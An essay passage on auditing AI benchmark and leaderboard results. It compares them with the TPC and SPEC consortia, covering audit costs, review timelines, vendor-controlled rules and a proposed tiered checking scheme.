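For many AI results, the labor in an audit would cost more than the computing. AISI's long cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average, so repeating 100 of them would cost around $1,000. Repeating ten of the ARC-AGI-3 games from GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run would cost about $3,150. A specialist who spends a week on logs and billing records would probably charge more than either. A large developer could easily afford this, but a university group that publishes ten results a year might not.

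Slow procedures are a bigger problem for AI than for databases. The TPC normally allows 60 days for formal review of a main benchmark's draft, and the members' ballot can take up to 60 more. An AI developer might release two models in that time. By the dates Maier gives, Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 after 60 days, the same length as the TPC's challenge period. The TPC lets companies advertise a result while it is still under review, and an AI body would have to do the same, with a visible label.

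Member companies, mostly vendors, also control the rules. Membership costs $15,000 a year, according to the TPC. It says it would welcome more customers as members, but few want to spend the time and money. The TPC defends the arrangement as "foxes guarding the foxes", arguing that competitors keep each other honest.

Relying on a consortium's members to complain about each other works when one company's cheating hurts the others, but it works less well when they would all benefit from the same omission. For example, every AI provider might prefer not to reveal how many parallel attempts its most expensive product makes, and none would have a reason to complain. A consortium for AI evaluations should therefore give votes to customers, academics and independent evaluators, and pay for their time if necessary.

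Strict rules may also discourage testers from submitting results. SPEC CPU 2017 has no compulsory audit, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* reports that the Intel ruling alone affected more than 2,600 entries. TPC-R required an audit and attracted only two. These figures do not isolate the effect of auditing, because TPC-R probably had little appeal to customers anyway, and the TPC describes its tests as far more complex and time-consuming than running standard software. Yearly counts of TPC results from before and after 1994 would be better evidence, especially if compared with counts for similar benchmarks that did not introduce an audit.

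An AI leaderboard can limit the risk by basing the depth of each check on how the score is used. Reviewers could examine the logs of every entry within ten business days, as the TPC's Express boards do. A full audit, with billing records and reruns, would be necessary only when a developer cites the score as evidence that a model is safe or when a large purchase depends on it.
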